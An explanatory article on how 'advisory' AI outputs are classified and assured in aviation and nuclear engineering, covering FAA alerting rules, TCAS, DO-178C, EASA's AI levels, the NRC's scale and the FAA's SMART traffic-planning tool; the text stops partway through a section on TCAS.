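# Advisory AI outputs in aviation and other safety-critical engineering: status, early warning and reliance

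## What an advisory output is in safety-critical engineering

In aviation, nuclear power, chemical plants and other fields where a mistake can kill people, engineers separate the systems that make decisions from the systems that inform whoever makes them. An advisory output is an assessment, prediction or recommendation that may inform a decision but cannot make it or carry it out. Most AI-generated assessments in these fields are advisory. The term predates these AI systems, and engineers have used it in several senses, some of which are unrelated to how dangerous a wrong output would be.

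An airliner coming in to land, for example, should be settled by about 1,000 feet above the airfield: on the glide path, close to its target speed, with flaps and landing gear set, and descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. If it isn't, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around (climb away and try again). Crews often land anyway. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026) reported a rise in unstable approaches that crews continued to a landing. Many of these end uneventfully, which makes it easy to mistake the habit for a safe one.

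Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025), in *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches*, tested a cockpit aid for landing approaches in a research simulator at the Technical University of Munich. The aid uses a machine-learning model trained on flight data from Airbus A320-family aircraft. Four nautical miles from the runway, the model uses airspeed, energy, flap setting, wind and other data to score how likely the approach is to stay stable. If the score falls below a threshold, the word STABILIZE appears in yellow on the pilots' main flight display. The aid takes no other action, and the pilots may slow down, extend the flaps, go around, or carry on as before.

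On recorded flights, 85% of the model's predictions of instability were right, but it predicted only 53% of the approaches that became unstable. The simulator trial was much smaller, with five airline pilots and 24 approaches in the results, eight of them unstable. The model flagged two of the 24, one of them wrongly, and the pilots went around once. That is far too little evidence to judge the aid, especially as the simulated aircraft was a smaller type than the one in the training data. The pilots' comments on timing are more informative. The 1,000-foot gate is roughly three miles out, so a message at four miles leaves one mile, or about 25 seconds at 140 knots, to correct the approach. One pilot described the message as preparation for a go-around, and another asked for it at six miles.

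### Three properties behind one word

Calling the STABILIZE message "advisory" could mean that the crew decides what to do, that little harm follows if the message is wrong, or that the aid is on trial and no airline may yet base an official decision on it. All three are plausible for the Munich aid, but for other systems some are true and others are not, so one can't be inferred from another.

Authority is the ability to make a decision without another party's approval. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the pilot remains the first decision-maker on board and the last resort when something abnormal happens, even though a modern autopilot can fly almost every phase of a flight. Whether a system has authority is a separate question from whether it contains AI. *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (Pham, 2023) reproduces a finding on this point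 that an advisory subcommittee on aircraft safety gave to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The subcommittee found that conventional deterministic software can run an autonomous aircraft, while a machine-learning system can be limited to giving a flight crew advisory information.

Severity is the harm that could follow from a wrong or missing output. A system that only displays information can have more severe failures than one that acts on its own. The attitude display, or artificial horizon, only shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down. But a pilot in cloud has no other reliable sense of which way is up, and FAA guidance on electronic displays classifies misleading attitude information on both pilots' main displays as catastrophic, the gravest category. A controller that dims the cabin lights on a schedule acts without human approval, but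 a fault in it would only inconvenience passengers.

Whether a system is approved for service is a separate question from whether it controls the aircraft and how much harm an error could do. In 2023, machine-learning programs flew the X-62A, a modified US Air Force fighter, in mock dogfights, with safety pilots aboard to take over if necessary. The programs directly controlled the aircraft, an error could have destroyed it, and the whole system was experimental. The attitude display controls nothing and has been in everyday service for generations.

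Specialists blur these properties too. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, lists ways to scale up "from low-criticality advisory systems to safety-critical systems" among its research needs. That is a reasonable order of work, but it puts advisory systems at the opposite end of the scale from safety-critical ones such as the attitude display.

Severity also depends on how people use an output. A missed prediction from the Munich aid has little effect as long as the pilots watch their speed as they always have. If they come to treat a blank display as confirmation that the approach is fine, the same miss takes away a check, even though the software has not changed.

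### The lowest of three alert levels

On the flight deck, "advisory" has a narrower meaning, which concerns urgency. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the alerting rule for large aeroplanes, sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know and respond:

- A warning is for a condition that needs immediate awareness and an immediate response. Its colour is red.
- A caution needs immediate awareness and a later response, and is amber or yellow.
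- An advisory needs awareness and may need a later response. It can be any colour except red or green.

Warnings and cautions must also attract attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. Designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, and must design any control for silencing a faulty alert so that pilots cannot operate it by habitual reflex. The rule dates from 1977, when it dealt with discrete coloured lights. The FAA first amended it in 2010, by which time cockpits combined lights, sounds, vibration and text messages.

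All three levels leave the decision with the crew. A red engine-fire warning is therefore an advisory output in the broad sense, but classifying it as an advisory in the narrow sense would be a serious error. The two senses are easily confused, as the Munich aid shows. Its message is yellow, which makes it a caution under the FAA rule, and Beller and colleagues call it a caution in one place but refer to the aid's "advisories" in another. One of their pilots said it should be an advisory because the 1,000-foot gate already provides the hard limit.

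### Advisories that crews must obey

The word "advisory" is used most loosely in collision-avoidance equipment, where it can mean an instruction. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks the radio transponders of nearby aircraft. It issues a traffic advisory when another aircraft may come too close, so that the crew can look for it and get ready. A resolution advisory is an instruction to manoeuvre vertically, such as "Climb, climb", and comes about 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. Procedures give the pilot about five seconds to begin responding, and under international rules, crews must follow the instruction even if it conflicts with an air traffic controller's.

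A resolution advisory is a warning under the alerting rule, and cockpits show it in red. It is still called an "advisory" because the pilot, at least formally, decides to fly the manoeuvre. In practice, the pilot has no time to check whether the equipment is right. On several Airbus types, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre unless the pilot disconnects it. According to the FAA, the newer ACAS X standard replaces an algorithm that engineers designed around scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning.

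*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. For the choice of what to do, the model uses a ten-step scale. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At step 4 it suggests one course of action, at step 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At step 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human. An output stops being advisory at step 5, because the computer can then carry out the decision.

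The Munich aid automates acquisition and analysis. Its one-word message is phrased as a command, but the crew must still find out what is wrong and choose a remedy. The pilots disliked this, and one estimated that it takes three more seconds to work out which parameter the message refers to. They suggested something closer to "airspeed high – use drag", which would be a step 4 recommendation. The crew would have the same authority and less thinking to do, which helps if the recommendation is right. A traffic advisory also stops at analysis. A resolution advisory includes the choice of manoeuvre, and with the Airbus autopilot function engaged the equipment performs all four functions, though the output is still called an advisory.

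### How aviation ranks failures

Aviation has a well-developed method for ranking failures by severity, and it applies in the same way whether or not an output is labelled "advisory". Engineers list the ways in which a function can fail, including by giving misleading information, and rank each failure condition by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The rank sets a limit on how often the failure may happen. It also sets a development assurance level, from A to E, which determines how rigorously the developer must work. For large passenger aircraft, the scheme is as follows:

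| Failure condition | Effect | Probability target, per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to perform reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Below about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload, possibly injuries | Below about 10⁻⁵ | C |
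| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or increase in workload | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | D |
| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The probabilities suit hardware, which wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, but fails when certain inputs trigger a mistake already in it. Butler and Finelli showed in 1993 that testing cannot rule out such mistakes to the standard required at the top of the table. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a tester must run the software for about 3/λ hours without a failure. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. For 10⁻⁵, it is 300,000 hours, which a hundred airliners can fly in a year.

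The assurance levels replace this impossible test. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and documenting at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. When an applicant meets them, regulators accept the disciplined process as sufficient reason to believe that no dangerous mistake remains, even though the applicant has not measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

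The level depends on the aircraft and its use as well as on the function. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a small drone system whose failure could lead to loss of control, although such a system on an airliner would need level A. The FAA calls this range of acceptable risk, from experimental flights to scheduled passenger services, the safety continuum.

### Why learned models do not fit

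The disciplined process is based on written requirements. Engineers begin with what the aircraft must do, derive what each system must do, then what each item of hardware or software must do, and finally write the code. Every link should be traceable in both directions, so that a reviewer can find which requirement a piece of code serves and which tests cover a requirement.

Machine learning breaks the chain of requirements near the bottom. The designer of a neural network chooses its general shape and training data, and the training procedure then sets thousands of weights or far more. In the FAA's analysis, these weights are in effect the lowest-level requirements, but nobody can derive them from the level above or show that together they cover it. Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on AI, illustrated the problem with a network's code, which amounts to a few nested loops that multiply, add and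 apply a function. A DO-178C review can verify that this code carries out the network's arithmetic but not that the weights satisfy the functional requirements, so the same code would pass with useless weights.

The Munich aid, for example, records the five inputs that most influenced each prediction. In a sample record from Beller and colleagues, airspeed at four miles ranks second, as a pilot might expect, but the altimeter's pressure setting ranks first and the date ranks fifth. There may be a sound reason for this, since the date might stand in for seasonal weather. But no engineer would have specified this ranking as a requirement, so a reviewer has no requirement to trace it to.

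*Forecasting Unstable Approaches with Boosting Frameworks and LSTM Networks* (Martínez, Fernández and colleagues, 2019) notes that the definition of an unstable approach depends on the airline. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, allows up to 20 knots above the reference speed, while the Munich team allowed 10. An alarm for an approach flown 15 knots above the reference speed would be correct under the Munich team's definition but false under the Foundation's.

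Failure analysis is also harder with a learned model. Engineers usually list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences upwards through the system. The FAA warns that a learned model's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable at all. It considers the largest challenge to be showing "innocuity", which roughly means that the system does nothing harmful beyond its intended function.

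AI is harder to assure when the model keeps changing in service. The FAA uses "learned AI" for a model that developers train and then freeze. They can assess that version before it enters service, and assess each update the same way. "Learning AI" continues to adapt in operation, so there is no fixed version to assess, and the assurance would have to cover the learning process. In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for high-criticality learned AI might be possible in three to five years. It treated learning AI as a research topic and a lower priority.

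In the meantime, the FAA plans to begin with functions whose failure would be minor and move to more serious ones as experience accumulates. Starting there makes testing practical, because a fleet can gather meaningful evidence about these functions in a reasonable time. Progress on formal approval has been slow. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), which draws on a forum of about 240 aviation professionals in Brussels, found that AI-supported safety tools still lacked clearly defined routes to certification and approval. In Europe, the AI trustworthiness rules that the European Union's aviation regulator outlined to its Asia-Pacific counterparts in September 2026 were still a notice of proposed amendment (EASA, 2026). A developer with a promising model but no settled route to approval will probably find it easiest to leave the decision with a person.

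## The view that AI should advise and people should decide

Leaving the decision with a person is a practical choice for a developer with no settled route to approval. Many pilots, and some developers, think it is also the right one. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on Europe's proposed AI rules, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, said AI can support analysis but "human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority". It warned against any framework that seems to grant AI even limited operational authority where safety is at stake. Kairós Aeroespacial takes a similar view of FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system it is developing to help crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," the company said, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*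 (2026).

### The case for advice only

One argument for this view is that advisory tools leave existing responsibilities unchanged. Aviation already assigns each operational decision to somebody. The captain decides whether to land, the controller decides who may enter the runway, and a licensed engineer signs for a repair. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), considers accountability unaffected as long as AI assists people or works under their full oversight. Giving a system full authority would require deciding again who is responsible for what.

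Making one person clearly responsible for a decision can still be unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish used that phrase for people who take the blame for failures they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A controller who had four seconds to judge a recommendation would still be the person who approved it. So the argument from responsibility holds only if the person has enough time and information to decide otherwise. EASA accepts this, and told Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

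Another argument for this view is that a person can catch errors. In one of EASA's examples, an aid suggests the next radio frequency and the pilot validates or amends it. A pilot who has the published frequency can spot a wrong suggestion before using it. The Cockpit Association thinks AI particularly needs this kind of check. At the limits of the conditions it was built for, an AI system may stop giving answers or offer an invented solution without alerting the user.

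A human check could make wrong decisions much rarer. Suppose an aid gives a wrong recommendation once in 100 uses, and the person checking it misses one wrong recommendation in ten. A wrong decision then gets through once in 1,000 uses. But the one-in-ten figure has to be measured in cases where the aid was wrong. The figure will be higher if, for example, fog that causes the model's error also hides the runway from the controller. It will be higher still if people stop checking, which experiments on automation bias give reason to expect.

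The argument that probably appeals most to industry is that advisory systems can enter service sooner. If a person checks each output, a wrong one may do less harm, and developers can rely on the evidence they can produce now instead of waiting for full assurance methods. EASA also started before its rules were finished. In its 2023 roadmap, it reported that it was already applying its first concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A regulator writes these requirements for a particular project when existing rules don't cover a new technology.

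Developers of tools used outside the cockpit apply the same reasoning. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool that uses a language model to draft hazard scenarios grounded in incident reports. Its developers put it in EASA's category for systems that only augment a person's own analysis, because an expert reviews every scenario before it enters any document relevant to certification. That classification doesn't establish whether the expert would notice a hazard that the tool left out.

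However, EASA will not accept every advisory system. It will initially accept models trained on labelled examples only if no hardware or software item in the AI part needs assurance level A or B, the two most rigorous. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. For now, EASA would therefore reject a learned model that drove the pilots' attitude display, even though the display only provides information.

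### EASA's six levels

EASA's classification lets applicants apply the division between advising and deciding to a product. It starts from the four functions in the model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. EASA then asks how authority is split between the AI-based system and the end user, where authority means deciding without the other's approval.

| Level | What the AI-based system does | End user's authority |
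|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the choice of what to do | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions automatically under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions and carries them out under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person able to override it for safety | Limited, upon alerting |
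| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Not applicable |

A user with full authority can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B the user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions fairly independently, and the two divide the work as the situation changes. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot and shares tasks. At Level 3A a person steps in only when alerted and when safety or security requires it. For example, an operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end the flight of one that has a problem.

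A system is level 1B rather than 1A if it helps the user choose between courses of action. Level 1A covers sorting information, combining it and predicting what will happen next. A system reaches 1B when it presents at least two options, such as accepting or amending the suggested radio frequency. The Munich landing aid is close to the boundary. Its one-word message suggests 1A, but the more specific wording its pilots wanted would make it 1B.

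A system belongs to 2A rather than 1B if it can also carry out the choice. An assistant that sets up the aircraft for an approach is therefore 2A, even if it was the pilot who decided to begin. Outputs stop being advisory at roughly the same point on the scale by Parasuraman and colleagues.

EASA's text doesn't fully match its table. In the overview, the end user implements all actions at Level 1, but in a later note EASA allows some automatic action at that level and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. The inconsistency is greater at Level 2A, where another of EASA's examples is a system that decides, at the height where the crew must either land or go around, to continue an automatic landing. EASA credits the pilot with full authority because the pilot can overrule the system. But the system proceeds without anyone's approval, which is how EASA itself defines authority. A veto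 is valuable, but it is weaker than the sole decision-making authority that the pilots' association wants.

Several rules govern how an applicant assigns a level:

- The applicant classifies only systems that contain machine learning, and leaves out tasks that people or conventional equipment perform alone.
- The applicant looks at the whole task that the user performs with the system. A model that automatically picks the sharpest of four camera images makes a decision that no user would supervise, but that doesn't turn a display into Level 3B.
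- If several levels apply, the system takes the highest one, considering everything it is capable of.
- The level is static. Levels of automation can change during a flight, for instance when a pilot disconnects the autopilot, but the AI level stays the same.
- In case of doubt, the applicant assumes the higher level.

A system's level and its assurance level together determine how many of EASA's objectives the applicant must meet. A static level that reflects the system's full capability makes it harder for a developer to get approval for a modest use and then enable a more ambitious one. Rounding up has a similar effect in borderline cases, such as an alert whose wording could count as either a prediction or a recommendation.

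### A runway predictor at each level

A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway and should not be. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from an EASA representative, lists detecting incursions among the uses of computer vision. An imaginary control tower system shows how EASA's levels work as a developer adds features.

The first version of the system uses cameras and radar to show every aircraft and vehicle on a map, which EASA classes as Level 1A. The developer then adds a model that predicts where they will be over the next two minutes. If it predicts that a landing airliner and a crossing fuel truck will be on the runway at the same time, the map flashes. The system is still Level 1A because EASA counts prediction as augmentation, even though the flashing may be the only reason the controller acts.

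The third version is at 1B because it shows two options beside the flashing symbols: send the airliner around, or stop the truck. The controller still has to choose one and give the instruction by radio.

A fourth version adds an "accept" button that makes the system send the instruction to the truck and switch on red lights at the runway entrance. The controller makes the same decision as before, but it is now carried out by the system, which moves it to 2A. If the system switches on the lights by itself, and the controller can see and cancel every activation, 2A still seems the best fit, based on EASA's automatic-landing example. The system would reach 2B if it made some crossing decisions in relative independence and took over or handed back work as traffic changed. It would be at 3A if it ran all the crossings and called the controller only when something went wrong, and at 3B if there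 were no controller.

If an airport buys the fourth version but disables the button, the system is still at Level 2A, because the level reflects its full capability. A developer who wants a Level 1 product has to leave the function out.

The recommendation is at Level 1B, with full authority for the controller, whether it arrives two minutes before landing or in the last mile. Two minutes gives the controller time to look out of the window, check the radar and ask the truck driver where he is. In the last mile, the controller has a few seconds at most, because the crew also needs time to respond. EASA's level specifies who is entitled to decide, and the designer has to show separately that this person can realistically do so.

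The level is also a poor guide to how automated an airport is. Some American airports have runway status lights, which turn red without a controller's approval when surveillance data show that it is unsafe to enter or cross a runway. These lights would have no AI level because their logic is conventional, while a learned model that only draws the map would be at 1A.

### From guidance to proposed rules

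The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now trying to turn its approach into rules. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (an NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft issued for comment). EASA wrote it in response to the chapter of the European Union's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk AI. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, which apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

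EASA told Halldale that the proposal classifies systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. The proposal also keeps the concept paper's limit on how critical an AI system may be, at least initially, and its ban on learning in service. Developers must therefore train each update offline and introduce it through a documented change process. According to the regulatory affairs team at CAE, a flight-training company, anyone seeking authorisation would first have to complete a comprehensive risk assessment covering traditional failures and hazards specific to AI.

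EASA goes further than the pilots' association would like by including cooperative systems. Both say people should stay in charge. For the association, this means people make the decisions, but EASA would also let a system make some of them if a person can always step in.

The first proposal doesn't attach its requirements to particular aviation activities. EASA plans a second NPA to do that, and its terms of reference for the work list regulations on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic management and aerodromes, among other subjects. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan reported that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal.

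EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The draft covers more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also explores Level 3, where the end user may be at a remote location or absent.

EASA now also describes a Level 0, for systems that acquire and analyse information automatically, with no direct interaction with an end user and no link to decision-making. A model that cleans up sensor recordings for an archive might qualify. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, explains that the boundary between Levels 0 and 1 depends only on whether an end user interacts directly with the system. If that is right, someone could turn a Level 0 system into a Level 1 by putting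 its output on a controller's screen, without changing the model.

The essay also describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system replaces the human supervisor, which is very different from the view that people should decide.

Another idea in EASA's draft is to give credit for a net safety benefit. Regulators have traditionally certified systems by considering what happens when they fail, without giving credit for accidents they might prevent. According to the essay, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could have its required assurance level reduced by one step. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. This could bring a useful warning aid into service sooner, but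 it could equally help an automatic system that does a job better than people. Those who think AI should only advise would then need a reason to keep a person in charge of a task that the person does worse.

Approvals have been slow even at Level 1. In October 2024, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency's framework would enable certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, 2024). EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent AI work lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved system. There is no shortage of candidates, since the "AI Olympics" EASA held in Cologne that same week drew 50 submissions and had ten finalists, including FOR-DEC AI.

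Higher levels may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects the first for 3B in 2050. He advised training schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now. These forecasts deserve little confidence, because AI is changing fast and EASA has already drafted specifications for Level 2. But if they are roughly right, certified AI in European cockpits will mainly give advice for some years.

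### The nuclear regulator's levels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew its first boundary in a different place. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 sets out a provisional scale of AI and autonomy levels, which begins above zero with "insight":

- Level 0: the activity uses no AI.
- Level 1, insight: AI helps with optimisation, operational guidance or business processes, in ways that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control.
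- Level 2, collaboration: algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, and a person vets them and carries them out.
- Level 3, operation: algorithms make such decisions and act on them under human oversight.
- Level 4, fully autonomous: algorithms operate and control without relying on human intervention or oversight.

The NRC's scale puts purely advisory systems at Level 1 (insight) or Level 2 (collaboration), depending on their possible effect on the plant. EASA's 1A and 1B are also both advisory, but they differ in whether the system helps the user choose between options. For example, a model might predict when a pump will wear out. The NRC would class the model's output as insight if the pump supplies an office heating system, but as collaboration if the pump cools the reactor and the model recommends postponing its inspection. Under a scheme like EASA's,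 a prediction without a recommendation would be at 1A for either pump, and the assurance level would reflect the difference in danger.

The NRC's approach prevents anyone from assigning a dangerous recommendation to the lowest level merely because a person approves it. But it uses one number for both authority and severity, so a prediction that comes with no recommendation, but that engineers rely on for the reactor's cooling, fits neither Level 1 nor Level 2 neatly. EASA's two separate measures can describe that case better, as long as people don't read "Level 1" as meaning low risk.

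### SMART and the planning of American air traffic

The FAA's new traffic-planning system already uses advisory AI on a national scale. *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, an FAA fact sheet issued for the launch, identifies the problem as airlines, other operators and the FAA often planning from different data and on different timelines. Conflicts between their plans may come to light only when aircraft are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air, when the remaining remedies are expensive.

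SMART is a cloud-based platform that gives all of them the same information before flights depart. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and the number of controllers on duty, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA also lists airline schedules, airport capacity and airspace conditions as inputs. The AI uses these data to predict, hours or days in advance, where traffic will exceed the capacity of an airport or a piece of airspace. It recommends routes and timings, and updates its forecasts as conditions change. For example, if storms look likely to close a busy route at four in the afternoon, planners could reroute some flights that morning, before passengers have boarded.

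The FAA says that SMART does not control aircraft and that FAA staff must review its recommendations. It is a planning tool that works alongside the existing traffic management systems, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart. In EASA's terms, its forecasts would be at Level 1A and its recommendations at Level 1B, so the whole system would be at Level 1B.

Limited use of the system began around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. About seven weeks later, by 11 November, the FAA had taken it nationwide, as Broderick reported in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (2026). Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, was among the sceptics. His district includes Reagan National Airport, near which an airliner and an Army helicopter collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to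 ease fears about new AI air traffic control* that "a good conversation" with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of Beyer's worries.

The FAA's assurance about controllers answers the most alarming worry, that an AI system might be keeping aircraft apart over a crowded city. SMART works hours ahead, while controllers separate aircraft minutes or seconds ahead. SMART is also close to the best case for limiting AI to advice, because staff have time to question its recommendations and can revise a plan during the day, and controllers with their own radar can still prevent a collision if a plan is bad.

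Still, a bad plan could make the controllers' job harder. If SMART underestimates the traffic in a sector and the planners accept its forecast, the controller there will have more aircraft to separate than anyone intended. The controller is well placed to notice this, but only once the aircraft are arriving. The reviewers have to catch the mistake earlier, and they can't rework a forecast built from 200 streams of data. They can ask whether it looks plausible, compare it with the older systems' forecasts and draw on their experience of similar days. These checks should catch gross errors, but a forecast that is slightly wrong across many sectors would be much harder to notice.

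The FAA says its goal is "zero delays at the start of the day", along with lower fuel use and faster recovery from bad weather. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, also promised less stress for controllers and lower travel prices. Neither the fact sheet nor Ryan's report of the launch includes measured results. Seven weeks of autumn would not have provided much evidence anyway, since delays depend heavily on the weather and the worst of the thunderstorm season falls in summer. A convincing evaluation would compare days with and without SMART that had similar weather and demand. It would also record how often staff accepted, changed or rejected the recommendations, and how each decision turned out.

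The acceptance rate would be the most revealing of these figures. SMART can reduce delays only if planners usually follow its recommendations, so much of the benefit disappears if they reject half of them. A 99% acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that the review has become a formality, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which. The FAA could find out by checking whether the rejected 1% includes most of the bad recommendations.

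## The view that assurance should follow reliance, whatever the label

If traffic planners accept almost all of SMART's recommendations out of habit, SMART is in effect choosing the routes, even though FAA staff must review each recommendation. Some pilots and regulators therefore argue that the more people depend on a system, the stronger the evidence behind it should be. On this view, the label "advisory" rests on an assumption about how people will use the output, and regulators should check whether that assumption is realistic.

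Arithmetic supports this view. In the earlier example, a human check cut wrong decisions from one in 100 uses to one in 1,000. If people stop checking, wrong decisions become ten times more common, even though the software has not changed. The developer would have to cut the model's error rate to a tenth to restore the original risk.

Aviation's probability targets for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures differ by a factor of 100 from one level to the next. A human check would therefore justify moving down one row of the table only if people caught 99 of every 100 wrong outputs.

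### One standard for every system

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the worldwide federation of pilots' associations, set out the pilots' case in a 2025 joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They want regulators to certify AI to the same standard as any other aviation system, whether it is used on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance. In their view, the label "AI" should not excuse less scrutiny. They consider "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can trace, unsuitable for these uses.

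They also want authority to match liability. Pilots, controllers and maintenance staff answer for the outcome of AI-assisted decisions, so they should have enough control and understanding to match that responsibility. ECA and IFALPA worry that sharing decisions with an AI system would make it unclear who is liable, and that people might then act to shift the blame instead of choosing the best outcome. For example, a captain who wrongly overrides a recommendation may face harder questions than one who follows a bad recommendation. That gives the captain a reason to follow it, even with full formal authority to override it.

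The manufacturers also ask for equal treatment, but they want the common standard to be a maximum, not the minimum that pilots want. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, argues in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* that AI should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk profile. The manufacturers want regulators to assess a model's role in the whole system, whereas the pilots want to see how the model produces its output. A strict ban on untraceable reasoning would exclude most neural networks, however well they performed in tests.

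EASA takes a position between the two, telling Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026 that the amount of assurance should depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. It applies the same principle to engineering tools, which may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. A developer can't satisfy the questions EASA suggests for applicants just by saying that a person has the final say. Regulators would ask which decisions or actions a system may influence, what people should not use it for, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

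### Why false information can be worse than none

Conventional safety assessment already works this way. When engineers assess what happens if a display fails, they treat missing information separately from false information that nobody detects.

Suppose an airliner is climbing through cloud at night and both pilots' main attitude displays go blank. The failure is serious, but the crew can see it and know which instrument to use. They keep the wings level with the standby horizon, a smaller instrument with its own sensors.

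Suppose both main displays show the aircraft rolling slowly to the left when it is actually level. The pilot flying corrects to the right, and keeps correcting as the false roll continues. The aircraft banks further and further to the right while the main displays show it level. The standby horizon shows the actual bank, but it is one small instrument, and the two large ones agree with each other. The crew may lose control before they work out which is right.

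The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), its guidance on electronic displays, gives example classifications for these failures. The probability targets here come from the general severity scheme:

| Attitude failure | Classification | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both main displays lost, standby working | Major to hazardous | Below about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ |
| False information on the standby only | Major | Below about 10⁻⁵ |
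| False information on one main display | Hazardous | Below about 10⁻⁷ |
| False information on both main displays | Catastrophic | Below about 10⁻⁹ |
| All displays lost, including the standby | Catastrophic | Below about 10⁻⁹ |

False information on both main displays must therefore be 100 to 10,000 times rarer than losing them. The display has no authority in either case, but pilots stop relying on a blank screen and keep relying on one that shows false information.

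False information isn't always rated worse than missing information. The FAA rates both the loss of all vertical speed displays and misleading vertical speed on both sides as major. For engine instruments, the rating changes with how much the crew's reading of them is relied on, because it depends explicitly on what else protects the engine. Losing required indications for more than one engine is normally rated no higher than hazardous, because the engine's own computer keeps it within safe limits. The FAA raises the rating for the same loss to catastrophic if the crew's reading of the instruments is the main protection.

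The guidance also covers the display of crew procedures, a function many AI developers would like to provide. The FAA rates a misleading display of these procedures anywhere from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure. A cockpit assistant that retrieved the wrong checklist after an engine fire would only be giving advice, but that advice could lead the crew to shut down the working engine.

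One remedy is for equipment to detect a false value and, as the FAA wants, remove it from the screen or put an X through it, so that the loss is visible. The detector should be independent of whatever caused the error, so the processor that calculated a value should not also check it. This is a problem for the confidence levels that ECA and IFALPA want AI systems to show. If a neural network produces both a recommendation and its own confidence score, one fault in the training data could lead to a wrong recommendation with a high confidence score.

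The Munich landing aid has a related weakness. Its display is blank when the model predicts a stable approach, and would presumably also be blank if the model had stopped working. A "monitoring" light, driven by a separate check, would let pilots tell the two cases apart. It would not alert them to unstable approaches that a working model fails to predict.

### How the equipment produces a resolution advisory

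Collision-avoidance equipment provides the best-documented case of an advisory that people must rely on. One such system, TCAS, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to find their distance, direction and altitude. It then estimates the time until each aircraft will be closest, roughly by dividing its distance by the closing speed.

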